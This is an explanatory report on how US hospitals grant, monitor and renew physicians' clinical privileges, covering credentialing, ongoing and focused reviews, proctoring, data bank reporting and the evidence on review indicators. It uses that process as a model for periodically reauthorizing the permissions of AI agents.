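# Ongoing Review of Physicians' Hospital Privileges as a Model for Reauthorizing AI Agents

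## How does a hospital decide what a physician may do, and what is the parallel for an AI agent?

Clinical privileges are a hospital's permissions for an individual physician to do specific work there, such as removing gallbladders, sedating patients, or reading heart scans. In the United States, they supplement the physician's state medical license. Unlike the license, they apply only at one hospital and cover only named procedures or kinds of care. They also expire, so every two or three years the hospital reviews each physician on its staff and decides whether to renew them. Since the late 2000s, the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, has also expected hospitals to monitor performance between these reviews.

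Organizations that use AI agents now face a similar decision. An agent needs permission to send payments or change records, and someone must later decide whether that permission should still hold. Hospitals have worked on their version of this problem for about sixty years, with mixed results.

### License, credentials and privileges

A general surgeon who moves to a new state and wants to operate at a hospital there needs a state license to practice medicine at all. However, the license neither authorizes her to perform specific procedures at that hospital nor establishes that she is competent to perform them (Olszyk, 2024, *Hospital Credentialing for the CMO*).

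The hospital starts with credentialing, which means verifying her license, training, experience and record at the source. Staff ask the medical school and the residency program directly rather than relying on her copies of the diplomas. They also query the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments, lost privileges and similar events. According to *Credentialing and Privileging Provider Profiling*, an article in the online clinical reference StatPearls, the checklist for a first application typically has 20 or 30 items and commonly takes 60 to 90 days to complete and verify. The Joint Commission (2025) also has the hospital check a picture ID to confirm that the applicant is the person in the documents. Olszyk's account of a 1989 case, *Insinga v. LaBella*, shows why this matters: a patient died under the care of a "Dr. LaBella" who was a fugitive with no medical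 qualifications.

The hospital then decides which privileges to grant. A privilege is permission for one practitioner to perform a defined procedure or kind of care at that hospital. Suppose the surgeon requests privileges for gallbladder removal, hernia repair and weight-loss surgery. Under the Joint Commission requirements, the hospital must weigh her relevant training, evidence that she is physically able to do the work, any available performance data from other institutions where she now holds privileges, and peer recommendations. The peers must be from her own discipline and know her work personally, and they comment on her judgment, technical skill and communication, among other things. Board certification helps, but the hospital's board must ensure that no privilege depends solely on certification or on membership in a specialty society, according to the Joint Commission's (2026) comparison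 of Medicare's rules with its own standards.

A hospital may have to refuse a surgeon's request to perform weight-loss surgery even if she is well qualified. CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, tells its hospital inspectors that a hospital cannot grant a privilege for a procedure it does not conduct. The hospital must also have the space, equipment and staff to support whatever it does permit. A privilege therefore depends on both the surgeon and the hospital, so the same surgeon can properly hold it at one hospital and not at another.

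Sources differ somewhat on how narrowly to define these permissions. The CMS guidance calls for appraising a practitioner's competence in "each task or activity" they have permission to perform. Olszyk, a hospital chief medical officer, advises against "laundry list" privileges and prefers core privileges, which bundle the ordinary work of a specialty into one grant. Bundles are easier to manage, but they also make it easier for a surgeon to keep permission for an operation she hasn't done in years.

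### Who makes the decision

The chair of the surgery department usually knows the work best and reviews the request. According to StatPearls, the file then goes to a credentials committee, then to the medical executive committee, which acts for the hospital's physicians, and finally to the governing body, usually a board of directors. Most voting members of the executive committee must be physicians who practice in the hospital, but board members need not be.

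The board still has the final say because it is legally responsible for the hospital. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2015) for governing bodies, the board appoints members of the medical staff after considering recommendations from existing members, who can judge surgery.

To speed up approval of an application without problems, the board may delegate its vote to a committee of at least two of its voting members, but not if the file is incomplete or the executive committee has made an adverse recommendation. The chief executive can grant temporary privileges for up to 120 days to an applicant who is waiting for a decision. Every new privilege, temporary or not, comes with a period of focused review (FPPE), a closer, time-limited check of the practitioner's performance.

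If the hospital refuses the surgeon a privilege or later restricts one, she can ask for a hearing before a panel that includes impartial peers, and she can appeal. A hospital that limits or revokes a privilege must report it to the authorities and databases that state and federal law specify, so that the next hospital to check her record can find it.

### The federal rule, and how long a privilege lasts

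The regulation behind this process is 42 CFR 482.22, one of the conditions of participation that a hospital must meet to treat Medicare patients and be paid for it. Many hospitals use Joint Commission accreditation to show that they meet these conditions. The regulation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) requires a hospital to have an organized medical staff, working under bylaws that the governing body has approved. The medical staff must examine the credentials of candidates, make recommendations on them, and "periodically conduct appraisals of its members." The bylaws must contain criteria for granting privileges and a procedure for applying those criteria to individuals.

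The regulation doesn't specify how often appraisals must happen or what they must measure. It is more specific about telemedicine. A hospital whose patients see a physician by video may rely on the credentialing and privileging decisions of the distant hospital where that physician is based, instead of making its own. In exchange, it must review the physician's performance with its patients and send the results to the distant hospital, including, at a minimum, every adverse event that results from the service and every complaint.

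The CMS guidance recommends, but does not require, an appraisal at least every 24 months. That wording dates from 2008 and appears to be still in force, since CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) lists well over a hundred changes to the hospital manual but none to the guidance on periodic appraisal. The Joint Commission has moved its limit from two years to three, "or for the period required by law and regulation if shorter," according to the new wording quoted in Meldi and Ford's *Revised EP for Licensed Practitioner Evaluations* (2023). CMS approved the change on November 2, 2022, according to the *Three Year Reappointment Navigational Resource* (2023) from NAMSS, the association of the staff who handle reappointments. The agency had no concerns so long as three years was consistent with local or national standards of practice.

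State law can still shorten the term. According to JD Supra's *California Law May Limit Hospitals’ Ability*, a physician in California commits unprofessional conduct by practicing at a hospital with at least five physicians on staff and appointments longer than two years. In practice, the limit in 2026 is therefore three years, or two where state law requires it. The Joint Commission renumbered its medical staff standards in January 2026, but its *Accreditation 360* (2025), a training webinar on the new manual, presented the expectations as unchanged.

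This periodic decision, which renews both staff membership and privileges, is called reappointment. The surgeon applies again, and the hospital rechecks her license and certification and reviews her results there. Meldi and Ford put the cost at $600 to $800 per applicant and note that the process can often take six months. They favor the longer interval, arguing that ongoing monitoring already requires much the same analysis and that frequent renewals duplicate it. Both have positions with NAMSS, which campaigned for the change, and they offer no data on patient outcomes. Their argument is sensible if the monitoring works, but if it doesn't, a weak surgeon keeps her privileges for an extra year before the next reappointment decision.

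### Why hospitals took on the duty

Early hospitals left physicians' competence largely to the physicians themselves. According to Olszyk, a doctor could typically join the staff with a medical license and a letter of introduction. The law encouraged this, because courts tended to treat a hospital as a place that supplied rooms and nurses while physicians acted on their own responsibility. Wiet (2005), in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital and Its Legacy*, calls this position the "hotel defense."

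The case in Wiet's title did much to end it. In November 1960, 18-year-old Dorrence Darling broke his leg in a college football game. The physician on emergency call at a small Illinois hospital, Dr. John Alexander, put the leg in a plaster cast. Darling was soon in great pain, and his toes swelled, darkened and went cold. Over the next three days Alexander notched the cast, cut it back and finally split it with a saw, cutting the leg on both sides. After two weeks in the hospital, Darling was moved to St. Louis, where surgeons tried to save the leg but eventually had to amputate it below the knee.

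Alexander settled, but the hospital fought the case. It argued that only a licensed individual can practice medicine and that a hospital was "powerless under the law to forbid or command any act by a physician." It said its duty was to select physicians with reasonable care, and that nobody could expect more unless something pointed to incompetence. The Supreme Court of Illinois disagreed in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965) and upheld a $110,000 judgment against the hospital. It found that the jury could reasonably have blamed the hospital either because the nurses had not checked the circulation in the leg often enough or because the hospital had neither reviewed Alexander's work nor required a consultation.

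The decision is narrower than its reputation. It concerned the review of one patient's treatment while he was in the hospital, and it did not require hospitals to reassess every physician on a schedule. Darling's lawyers had also argued that the hospital should have made Alexander update his operative methods, but the court did not base its ruling on that. The case had broad influence because it allowed juries to consider accreditation standards, state licensing regulations and the hospital's own bylaws in deciding what the hospital should have done, though none of these was conclusive. Wiet, a former general counsel of a large Chicago hospital, credits this with giving "teeth" to accreditation standards, since a hospital that ignored them now risked a large judgment. Later cases extended the duty to a physician's first appointment. In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981),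 as Olszyk recounts it, a hip operation left a patient with a paralyzed leg, and it emerged that other hospitals had already restricted the surgeon or turned him away.

Hospitals met the duty mainly by renewing privileges periodically. But a committee that opens a file every two years and finds no complaints will probably renew, whether the physician is excellent or merely lucky. The Joint Commission's older standards already asked medical staffs to use performance information when judging competence. In 2007 (the date given in *Comparison of Two Simulated Procedural Assessment Formats in Attending Emergency Physicians*), the Commission went further and required focused review and ongoing review (OPPE), the routine monitoring of everyone who holds privileges. *New medical staff standards aim to ID problems before sentinel events occur*, a trade article about the change, quotes two interviewees.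 Zarone expected the main difficulty to be the belief that performance needs serious evaluation only "once every two years, at reappointment." Herringer warned against waiting for an incident: "If nothing happens, then you have never looked at anybody."

The Joint Commission meant "ongoing" fairly literally. Its published answer to a question about frequency, quoted by the law firm Horty Springer (2012), was that a review every twelve months "would be periodic rather than ongoing." Hospitals have found ongoing review difficult. Surveyors recorded more than 200 shortcomings in it in the year to May 2025, according to the Joint Commission webinar, making it among the most common problems they found with medical staffs.

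### AI agents and their configurations

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions with limited human direction. For example, a model is an agent when a company connects it to its email and payment systems and tells it to settle the month's invoices, but the same model would hardly be one if it only drafted a letter to a supplier.

An agent's configuration is the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools, data access and memory that the company has put to work. For an invoice agent, this might be a particular release of a commercial model, two pages of written instructions that limit any payment to $5,000, tools for reading invoices and sending money, access to the purchase records, and stored notes on past disputes. Raising the payment limit or switching to a newer model changes the configuration, even if the agent's name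 stays the same.

The hospital's layers of permission map onto this reasonably well.

| | Surgeon | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | State license | General approval of the underlying model |
| Check of the record | Credentialing | Confirming the model version, test results and past incidents with whoever produced them |
| Specific permission | Privilege to remove gallbladders at this hospital | Permission for this configuration to pay invoices up to $5,000 at this company |
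| Renewal | Reappointment | Reauthorization |

The top row is the loosest match, because a state board licenses physicians under statute, whereas approval of a model may come from its developer, a customer's security team or, under some proposals, a public licensing body. The row for specific permission matters most. A licensed surgeon may be the wrong person to perform a given operation in a given hospital, and likewise a model that does well on general tests may be a poor choice for paying a particular company's suppliers, given the company's records and the staff who check the results.

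The comparison is imperfect. The surgeon who passes the ID check in March is still the same person in September, perhaps slightly more practiced or more tired, but an agent's supplier can replace its model over a weekend, and an employee can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon. One configuration can also run as a thousand copies at once, so a fault that would be limited to one surgeon may appear in every copy on the same day. Even if the configuration stays the same, the work around the agent can change. This report uses "drift" to mean any change in an agent's performance after approval, whether the agent or its surroundings changed.

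A company that approves an agent carefully and then waits for complaints is taking roughly the same position as the Illinois hospital in 1965, that good selection is enough until something points to incompetence. The alternative is reauthorization, in which the company decides, at a set date or after a set event, whether the agent keeps, loses or changes its permissions. To do this, the company needs criteria for when a permission should continue, shrink or end.

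## How do ongoing and focused reviews work?

Between reappointments, a hospital accredited by the Joint Commission uses ongoing review (OPPE) and focused review (FPPE). Stony Brook Medicine's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE) Policy* (2023) describes ongoing review as a screening tool and focused review as the follow-up that determines whether an outlier is "true or false."

Since January 2026, the Joint Commission's rules for focused review have been in standard MS.18.02.01 and those for ongoing review in MS.18.02.03. Older hospital policies still cite the previous numbers, MS.08.01.01 and MS.08.01.03. When it renumbered the standards, the Joint Commission also cut the manual from 1,551 hospital requirements to 774, according to *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026). The Joint Commission says its expectations haven't changed, and the wording on ongoing review supports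 this. Under the Joint Commission (2023) edition, departments already chose the data, and hospitals had to use the results to decide whether to continue, limit or revoke a privilege.

### Ongoing review, step by step

Each department first chooses which indicators to track, such as a surgeon's infection rate or the share of her patient histories completed within 24 hours, and the medical staff approves them. Joint Commission's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)*, a page of guidance for hospitals, recommends combining numbers with qualitative evidence such as chart reviews, complaints and colleagues' opinions. Numbers alone may show only that a document exists, not whether it is good. Under Holy Cross Germantown Hospital's *Medical Staff Performance Assessment Plan*, department chairs choose both indicators with enough cases for statistics, such as length of stay, and rare events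 that deserve attention every time.

The hospital's quality staff then compile a report on each practitioner, using data that must include work done at that hospital. Under Stanford Health Care's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)* (2023), practitioners can open their own reports at any time, so a surgeon can see that her results have worsened without waiting for her department chief to tell her.

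Next, a designated reviewer, usually the department chair, examines the report. If the data concern the quality of care itself, such as how well a surgeon performed an operation, the reviewer's qualifications should be essentially equal to the physician's. The Joint Commission lets the medical staff choose the interval between reviews, up to 12 months. The answer that Horty Springer quoted in 2012 was stricter and ruled out a 12-month cycle as merely periodic. Some hospitals review more often than required. Stony Brook and Stanford do so every eight months, and Holy Cross Germantown does so twice a year.

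Hospitals also need to make sure the reviewer does the work. Under AdventHealth Hendersonville's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation [OPPE]* (2025), the chair has 30 days to complete a review, and the quality manager reports late reviews to the credentials committee. At Stanford, a reviewer who is a week or two late gets a second email, and the chief of staff gets an alert.

The last step is a decision. A chair at AdventHealth Hendersonville must choose one of three conclusions:

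- The practitioner met all thresholds.
- The practitioner missed one or more thresholds, but there is no negative trend, so routine monitoring continues.
- The practitioner missed one or more thresholds and there is a negative trend, so a focused review begins.

The chair has to judge what counts as a negative trend, since the policy doesn't define one. At Stony Brook, if the chair and the chief medical officer don't agree on the final report, the case goes to the hospital's medical board.

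When a hospital analyzes the data, the Joint Commission expects it to decide whether to continue, limit or revoke the privilege, and to keep evidence of that decision even if the results are good. The hospital can also revoke a privilege it no longer needs, or suspend one until the practitioner asks to reactivate it. At reappointment, the AdventHealth chair re-examines the latest 24 months of ongoing and focused reviews.

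### What starts a focused review

Every new privilege starts a focused review, for existing staff as well as newcomers. Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* allows no exemption for board certification, documented experience or reputation. If a surgeon gets temporary privileges on July 1 and the board doesn't meet until September 15, her focused review still starts on July 1.

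The hospital must decide in advance which criteria the evaluation will use, how to draw up a monitoring plan for the particular privilege, how to set the length of monitoring, and when to bring in an outside reviewer. A plan at Holy Cross Germantown Hospital specifies what to monitor, for how long, in how many cases, by which methods and against which outcomes.

Stony Brook's general requirement is that new privilege holders submit evaluations of only three cases within six months of starting clinical work, according to Klein's *Important Information Regarding Your Clinical Privileges*. If they miss that deadline, they get one more month, after which the hospital treats the privilege as "voluntarily relinquished."

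Stony Brook also exempts physicians who finished their training there within the past year if the program director attests to their competence. This seems to conflict with the no-exemption rule. The hospital could argue that focused review is meant for practitioners who lack documented evidence of competence at that hospital, and that its own recent trainees already have it.

A focused review of an existing privilege starts with a trigger, which is a result or event defined in advance. The Joint Commission requires hospitals to define their triggers clearly and allows either a single incident or evidence of a trend to serve as one. Klein lists Stony Brook's triggers, which include serious events that injure a patient, near misses, unusual patterns of care and complaints referred by senior physicians. Holy Cross Germantown has a list of events that always prompt a review of the individual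 case, such as a patient's return to the operating room within 24 hours. The hospital uses the review to find out whether the surgeon was at fault and doesn't presume so beforehand.

Once a concern has started a focused review, the hospital's methods can include chart review, simulation, proctoring, outside peer review and discussion with others who cared for the patient (Joint Commission, 2013). The hospital can extend the review period or switch methods. At Stony Brook, the review shouldn't affect the practitioner's other privileges in good standing. The hospital there may look outside for a reviewer if the only experts on its staff are the practitioner's partners or direct competitors.

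### Proctoring before, during and after a case

In proctoring, a qualified colleague observes a practitioner or checks her work case by case. Klein distinguishes three forms by timing. In prospective review, the practitioner presents a case and the planned treatment, and the evaluator says whether he agrees. In concurrent review, the evaluator watches the procedure as it happens. In retrospective review, he examines the case after care is complete and may interview the staff involved.

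The best form of review depends on the physician's work. When a physician mostly diagnoses and prescribes, there is no single moment to observe, so Stony Brook evaluates such physicians before the care, after it, or both. For a surgeon, observing the operation gives the most information and is the only way to prevent harm from a mistake made during it, but it takes up a second surgeon's time.

Proctors at Stony Brook evaluate surgeons but don't supervise or consult. They must hold unrestricted privileges for any procedure they watch, and they report promptly to the chief of service if they doubt the surgeon's competence. If a proctor believes someone is in imminent danger, the chief of service or the chief medical officer can halt the surgeon's privilege. For robotic surgery, the American Urological Association advises that proctors have completed at least 50 robotic cases, including 20 similar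 to the one they are watching, and that the patient consent to the proctor's presence. It also suggests that hospitals consider temporary privileges for visiting proctors, because they couldn't help without them if the operation went wrong.

Afterward, the evaluator fills in a form. At Stony Brook Medicine, evaluators record whether the practitioner recognized complications and managed them appropriately, and whether they themselves were "comfortable with all aspects of care." They rate the practitioner's skill as acceptable, unacceptable or impossible to evaluate.

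Hospitals usually set the length of proctoring as a number of cases, sometimes with a deadline. Under Stony Brook University Hospital's *Criteria for Privileges in Robotic Surgery*, the number depends on experience:

| Surgeon's background | Proctored cases | Independent cases reviewed afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 robotic cases in the past year, no qualifying robotic training in residency or fellowship | 5 | First 5 |
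| Fewer than 10 in the past year, but recent training with at least 30 robotic cases as primary surgeon | 3 | First 5 |
| At least 10 in the past year | 0 | First 5 |

Under the no-exemption rule, even the most experienced surgeon has her first five cases reviewed. CAMC (2019), a West Virginia hospital system, is stricter and requires the first proctored cases to be done within 90 days and every robotic case to be reviewed during the first six months.

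At Stony Brook, the surgeon must complete the cases and score 3, 4 or 5 in every category on the proctor's rating form before the proctoring can end. The proctor decides whether she needs more supervised cases. If he is satisfied, he recommends her to the director of robotic surgery. The department's credentials committee and the chief of service then decide whether she may operate alone.

### Practitioners with too few cases

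These reviews require enough cases to examine. A low-volume practitioner uses a privilege too rarely at a hospital for the hospital's own data to show competence. The Joint Commission's examples are a physician who only occasionally covers for colleagues on call and a specialist who gives a few consultations.

The hospital may supplement its data with data from another Medicare-certified organization where the practitioner holds the same privileges, but it must judge whether those data are relevant, timely and accurate. Even with outside data, it needs its own process for capturing whatever the practitioner does locally. Hospitals that share a Medicare certification number count as one organization for this purpose, but hospitals in the same chain with separate numbers do not.

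The rule makes sense because a surgeon's good results at another hospital are evidence of her skill, but little evidence of how she works with this hospital's nurses and equipment.

Some practitioners have no data anywhere that a hospital can use. Stony Brook Medicine requires practitioners to have five patient encounters every two years to keep clinical privileges. It moves volunteer faculty who fall short to a referring status. When full-time faculty fall short, it starts a focused review as soon as they resume any clinical work.

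Hospitals also set minimum volumes for particular procedures. To renew a robotic privilege, a surgeon needs 10 cases in two years at Stony Brook, 20 at Deaconess Hospital and 50 at CAMC. This fivefold range suggests that hospitals don't agree on how much practice is enough. At Deaconess, a surgeon with 3 to 19 cases must do one satisfactory case under a proctor before renewal, and a surgeon with fewer than 3 must start the credentialing process again. Deaconess counts cases from other hospital systems if it can verify them.

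### One surgeon, from new privilege to trigger

Dr. Hale, an invented general surgeon, has repaired hernias and removed gallbladders at her hospital for years and now wants to use its surgical robot. The hospital is also invented, but it applies real rules: Stony Brook's criteria for robotic surgery, AdventHealth Hendersonville's three conclusions for ongoing review, and the triggers in Stanford Health Care Tri-Valley's *Peer Review and Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE) Policy*.

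Hale has no robotic experience, so she observes three robotic operations and takes a training course. On March 1 the hospital grants her the privilege on the condition that she is proctored, and her focused review begins. By the end of April she has done five robotic operations with a proctor in the room. Her lowest mark is a 3, for camera control, and the department clears her to operate alone. A colleague then reviews her first five independent cases, finds nothing wrong, and closes the focused review in June.

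Her first ongoing review comes in November. She has done 18 robotic cases, above the minimum of 10 in two years, and her complication and readmission rates are within the department's thresholds. The chair records that she met every requirement, and her privilege continues.

In January of the following year, Hale leaves an operative report incomplete, and in May she orders a scan for a patient with a fever later than she should have. Both cases go to the hospital's quality committee. Under the Stanford Tri-Valley policy, a physician reviewer compares the care with what most experienced and competent clinicians would have done, and the committee votes on a rating. A "minor opportunity for improvement" might be an error that others could have made, while a "significant" one might be an error that others with the same training would not have made in the same circumstances. The committee rates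 both of Hale's cases minor.

At her second ongoing review, in July, her readmission rate is slightly above the threshold. The chair sees no negative trend and chooses the middle conclusion, so routine monitoring continues.

In September, Hale misses a hole in a patient's bowel during a robotic hernia repair, and the patient returns to the operating room within 24 hours. A staff member screens the case and assigns it to a physician reviewer, who thinks the care fell short. The committee asks Hale for her account before it votes, and she replies that scar tissue hid the injury. In late October, the committee rates the case significant. Hale could appeal the rating in writing to the medical executive committee, but she doesn't.

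Any of the following within 12 months meets Stanford Tri-Valley's threshold for concern:

- two cases rated significant
- one case rated significant and two rated minor
- four cases rated minor

Hale has received one significant and two minor ratings since January. If the committee had accepted her explanation and rated the bowel injury minor, she would have had three minor ratings and stayed below the threshold. Her count therefore depends on how her colleagues judged each case. When a physician reaches the threshold, the quality committee considers whether to recommend a focused review, and the medical executive committee decides. A single egregious event can also lead to a focused review, regardless of the count.

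In November the executive committee opens a focused review of Hale's privilege to perform robotic surgery. A proctor must be present at her next five robotic operations. She can still perform non-robotic operations without a proctor.

### Hearings and reports to the data bank

The new proctoring resembles Hale's proctoring in her first spring, but it has different legal consequences. A hospital must report to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) any action based on professional competence or conduct that adversely affects a physician's or dentist's privileges for more than 30 days, according to the NPDB's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions*. A requirement that a proctor attend or approve her operations is a restriction if it arises from doubts about her competence. Hale's five cases take seven weeks, so the restriction becomes reportable on its 31st day. The hospital didn't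 report her first round of proctoring because it was routine for a new privilege.

| What happens | Reportable? |
|---|---|
| Because of doubts about competence, a proctor must attend or approve cases for more than 30 days | Yes |
| Because of the same doubts, a colleague reviews cases only afterward | No |
| The hospital assigns every new privilege holder a proctor for 60 days | No |
| An emergency suspension over competence or conduct lasts more than 30 days, even if it isn't final | Yes |
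| The physician gives up a privilege for personal reasons while under investigation | Yes |
| The physician loses a privilege automatically because her board certification expired | No |
| The hospital denies renewal only because she did too few procedures | No |

Under the reporting rules in the first two rows, a hospital that wants to avoid a report has an incentive to choose the weaker check, reading Hale's records after the operation instead of watching her operate. It can also try to end a restriction just short of 31 days.

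If Hale gave up the robotic privilege in November, during her focused review, the hospital would have to report her to the NPDB. It would have had nothing to report if she had done so during her routine July review, because a routine review of all practitioners isn't an investigation, as NPDB's *Q&A* confirms. Stanford Tri-Valley's policy states that a focused review isn't an investigation under the hospital's bylaws either, but the NPDB doesn't consider itself bound by a hospital's definitions. It counts any formal, targeted process that follows concerns about a particular practitioner. The hospital would have to report Hale even if she resigned for personal reasons or didn't know about the investigation. She also couldn't avoid a report by agreeing to stop using the robot for a while, since the NPDB guidebook, as quoted on JD Supra, treats an agreement not to exercise privileges as a restriction.

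Lawyers dispute whether a hospital must report a physician who resigns before any investigation starts. The NPDB's guidance calls for a report when someone surrenders privileges to avoid an investigation. Hall Render (2019), a law firm, reads the federal statute more narrowly and argues that the hospital must report only if it agreed not to investigate in return for the resignation.

Hale stays and completes the five cases. The proctor gives her a 2 for tissue handling in two of them, and in January the executive committee recommends revoking her robotic privilege. She is entitled to the hearing and appeal that the Joint Commission requires for adverse decisions about the quality of care, including those on reappointment.

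A physician can lose a privilege without getting a hearing. If Hale had lost hers at Stony Brook for failing to submit her evaluation forms, the hospital would have treated the loss as voluntary and offered no hearing. A department chair can also suspend a physician immediately to protect patients from imminent danger, in which case her procedural rights apply only afterward.

Hale's panel hears from her and from the proctor and supports the recommendation. In April the board revokes her robotic privilege and leaves her other privileges in place. According to NPDB guidance, the hospital must report the action within 30 days and send a copy to the state licensing board. A hospital that substantially fails to report such actions can lose its federal legal immunity for peer review decisions for three years, and the government publishes the hospital's name.

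Suppose Hale also operates at a second hospital. Without an alert, that hospital might not learn of the revocation until it next checked her record, perhaps at her reappointment two years later. The NPDB's continuous query service is meant to prevent this delay by sending an enrolled hospital any new report on a practitioner. According to Vargas, the Joint Commission accepts the service in place of repeated checks once a hospital has made a baseline query. Someone at the second hospital still has to act on the alert, and Vargas notes that some hospitals using the service couldn't show they had considered the results at reappointment.

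## What do the reviews measure?

To decide whether Dr. Hale should keep her robotic privilege, her hospital needs to know how well she operates with the robot. Her ongoing reviews recorded how many robotic operations she had done and whether her complication and readmission rates stayed within limits. If those rates covered all her surgery, her routine gallbladder removals could have masked a problem with her robotic operations.

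### Six types of indicator

Hospitals track six main types of indicator. Many of the examples below come from the Joint Commission's guidance.

| Type | Examples | What it reveals about a robotic surgery privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Number of operations or consultations | Whether the surgeon is in practice, but not how well she operates |
| Paperwork | Patient histories completed within 24 hours, entries signed and dated | Almost nothing |
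| Process of care | Whether she ordered the right tests and chose suitable patients | Her judgment, if the cases reviewed were robotic |
| Outcomes | Infections, readmissions, length of stay | Whether patients came to harm, though not whether she caused it |
| Conduct | Complaints, breaches of the code of conduct | How she treats patients and staff, but little about her technique |
| Colleagues' judgment | Chart reviews, proctors' ratings, peer recommendations | Her technique, if the colleague has watched her use the robot |

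The number of procedures a physician has done is a rough guide to skill. *Peer evaluation and feedback for invasive medical procedures* (Thai, Louden et al., 2022) reviewed 32 studies in which physicians assessed each other's procedures. More experienced physicians generally scored higher, but one study found no significant difference between physicians who had done 100 colonoscopies and those who had done 1,000.

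The indicators that apply to everyone tend to be mostly about paperwork and conduct, because every practitioner has records to complete and colleagues to get along with. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* (Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) lists the requirements at Stanford's children's hospital: practitioners must meet annual education requirements, finish records on time, avoid suspension for late records, and have no patient grievances or behavioral incidents. A surgeon could meet all of these requirements and still be unsafe at robotic surgery, so the hospital relies on each clinical chief to choose further indicators for the specialty and collect the data.

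A good specialty indicator can be very informative. For colonoscopy, hospitals can use the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the physician finds at least one precancerous growth. Thai and colleagues note that a lower rate is associated with a higher risk of colorectal cancer after the examination. But the rate covers only part of the privilege. In one study they reviewed, colleagues watched videos of 13 physicians removing polyps, and their ratings didn't correlate with the physicians' detection rates. Finding a growth and removing it safely seem to be separate skills, so a hospital that tracks only detection rates learns little about how safely its physicians remove growths.

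Conduct indicators can also affect care in ways the hospital didn't intend. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* presents a survey of physicians. One surgeon wrote that they didn't dare put an emergency ahead of a colleague's scheduled case, because the anesthesia staff would file complaints. Another physician wrote, "I avoid patients that are moderate to high risk." These are individual comments, so they don't show how common the problem is. A physician who turns away difficult patients may also look better on outcome indicators.

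### What surveyors found in 2025

Joint Commission surveyors often find that hospitals have chosen poor indicators, or none. In 2025 they surveyed 2,076 hospitals and recorded 1,638 shortcomings against the medical staff standards, according to Vargas. The most common was failure to follow the hospital's own bylaws and policies, for example by leaving patient histories incomplete. The next three all concerned ongoing review:

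- **Second:** the hospital had no clearly defined process, or didn't follow it.
- **Third:** it didn't collect suitable data.
- **Fourth:** it didn't use the data in decisions about privileges.

The same three requirements also ranked second to fourth in 2024, in a slightly different order.

Some hospitals used the same generic data for everyone, typically record completion, length of stay and readmissions. They had no measures of clinical quality specific to anesthesia, psychiatry or radiology. Length of stay is a poor measure of an anesthesiologist and a worse one of a radiologist, who may never meet the patient. Other hospitals used figures for a whole group, so reviewers couldn't tell one member's performance from another's.

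Surveyors also found department chiefs relying on impressions or checklists without objective data. The Joint Commission accepts qualitative evidence, so a proper review can include a chief's assessment of particular cases. A general impression that someone is a good doctor is much weaker evidence, partly because the chief may know her mainly from meetings.

In several cases, the hospital had no ongoing-review data for a physician, advanced practice nurse or telemedicine practitioner who came up for reappointment. Some hospitals whose policies called for reviews twice a year did them only every two years, at reappointment, which is the practice that ongoing review was supposed to end.

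Vargas ranks these requirements without giving a count for each, so her figures don't show what share of hospitals failed to meet each one. A second accreditor, ACHC, has found similar problems, though. Its *Surveyor Newsletter 2025* (2025) reports files with missing clinical indicators and hospitals that didn't send ongoing-review data to the credentials committee.

### Do the indicators find poor performers?

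The Joint Commission expected that good data would help hospitals identify weak practitioners. "You will be able to look at the data and see outliers," Ron Wyatt, then one of its medical directors, said in Relias Media's *OPPE standards catch some facilities out*. He added that hospitals could then coach those practitioners.

In *The Joint Commission's Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation Process*, Donnelly, Podberesky and colleagues (2024) counted the practitioners in six hospital systems whom ongoing-review metrics alone had identified as outliers and who then lost a privilege, had one limited or failed to get it renewed. In the 2022 cycle, there were none among 12,854 practitioners. The reviews cost an estimated $50.20 in labor per practitioner per year, which is about $645,000 across the six systems and, by extrapolation, $78.5 million nationwide.

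The count of zero covers only one year and uses a narrow definition of success. It excludes surgeons who improved after seeing their own reports, and cases in which the data confirmed a concern a colleague had already raised. Donnelly had also argued for years that radiology should stop scoring its physicians. Still, if the indicators were good at finding dangerous practitioners by themselves, they should have found at least one among nearly 13,000.

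No study appears to have tested whether practitioners with better ongoing-review scores have better patient outcomes. Thai and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of peer assessment of procedures and also found none that linked peer assessment and feedback to patient outcomes. Only 4 of the 32 compared colleagues' ratings with other measures of quality.

### Do physicians agree about the same case?

When an indicator depends on a colleague's judgment, different colleagues should give similar results. *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012) tested this in radiology. Twenty-one specialist radiologists scored the same 25 cases using the scale from RADPEER, the main peer review system in American radiology. Every case was already flagged in a quality database as a possible error, and the researchers removed the original readers' names.

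The radiologists agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Their scores had a kappa of 0.11, which rose to 0.20 when the only question was whether each score was high enough to require further review. In 20 of the 25 cases, they disagreed about whether there had been any discrepancy. They would probably have agreed more often on routine scans, but a radiologist's privileges are more likely to depend on disputed cases like these.

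Reviewers can agree much more when they watch the work itself and fill in a detailed form. Thai and colleagues found 18 studies that measured agreement on such assessments, mostly from video or live observation, and agreement was at least moderate in all but two. Training the reviewers seems to matter. In one study of polyp removal, kappa was 0.32 among trained assessors and 0.07 among untrained ones, who couldn't tell experts from non-experts.

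Six of the studies estimated how much observation a reliable assessment needs. Their estimates ranged from one assessor rating three procedures to three assessors rating seven. One proctor scored five operations for Hale, which might be enough or far too few by these estimates.

### How many colleagues does a hospital need to ask?

Hospitals can also ask colleagues for their general opinion of a physician. *Evaluation of physicians' professional performance* (Overeem, Wollersheim and colleagues, 2012) studied questionnaires about 146 physicians at 26 Dutch hospitals. Fellow physicians, other co-workers and patients rated them on a nine-point scale. The physicians' ratings of themselves did not correlate with anyone else's.

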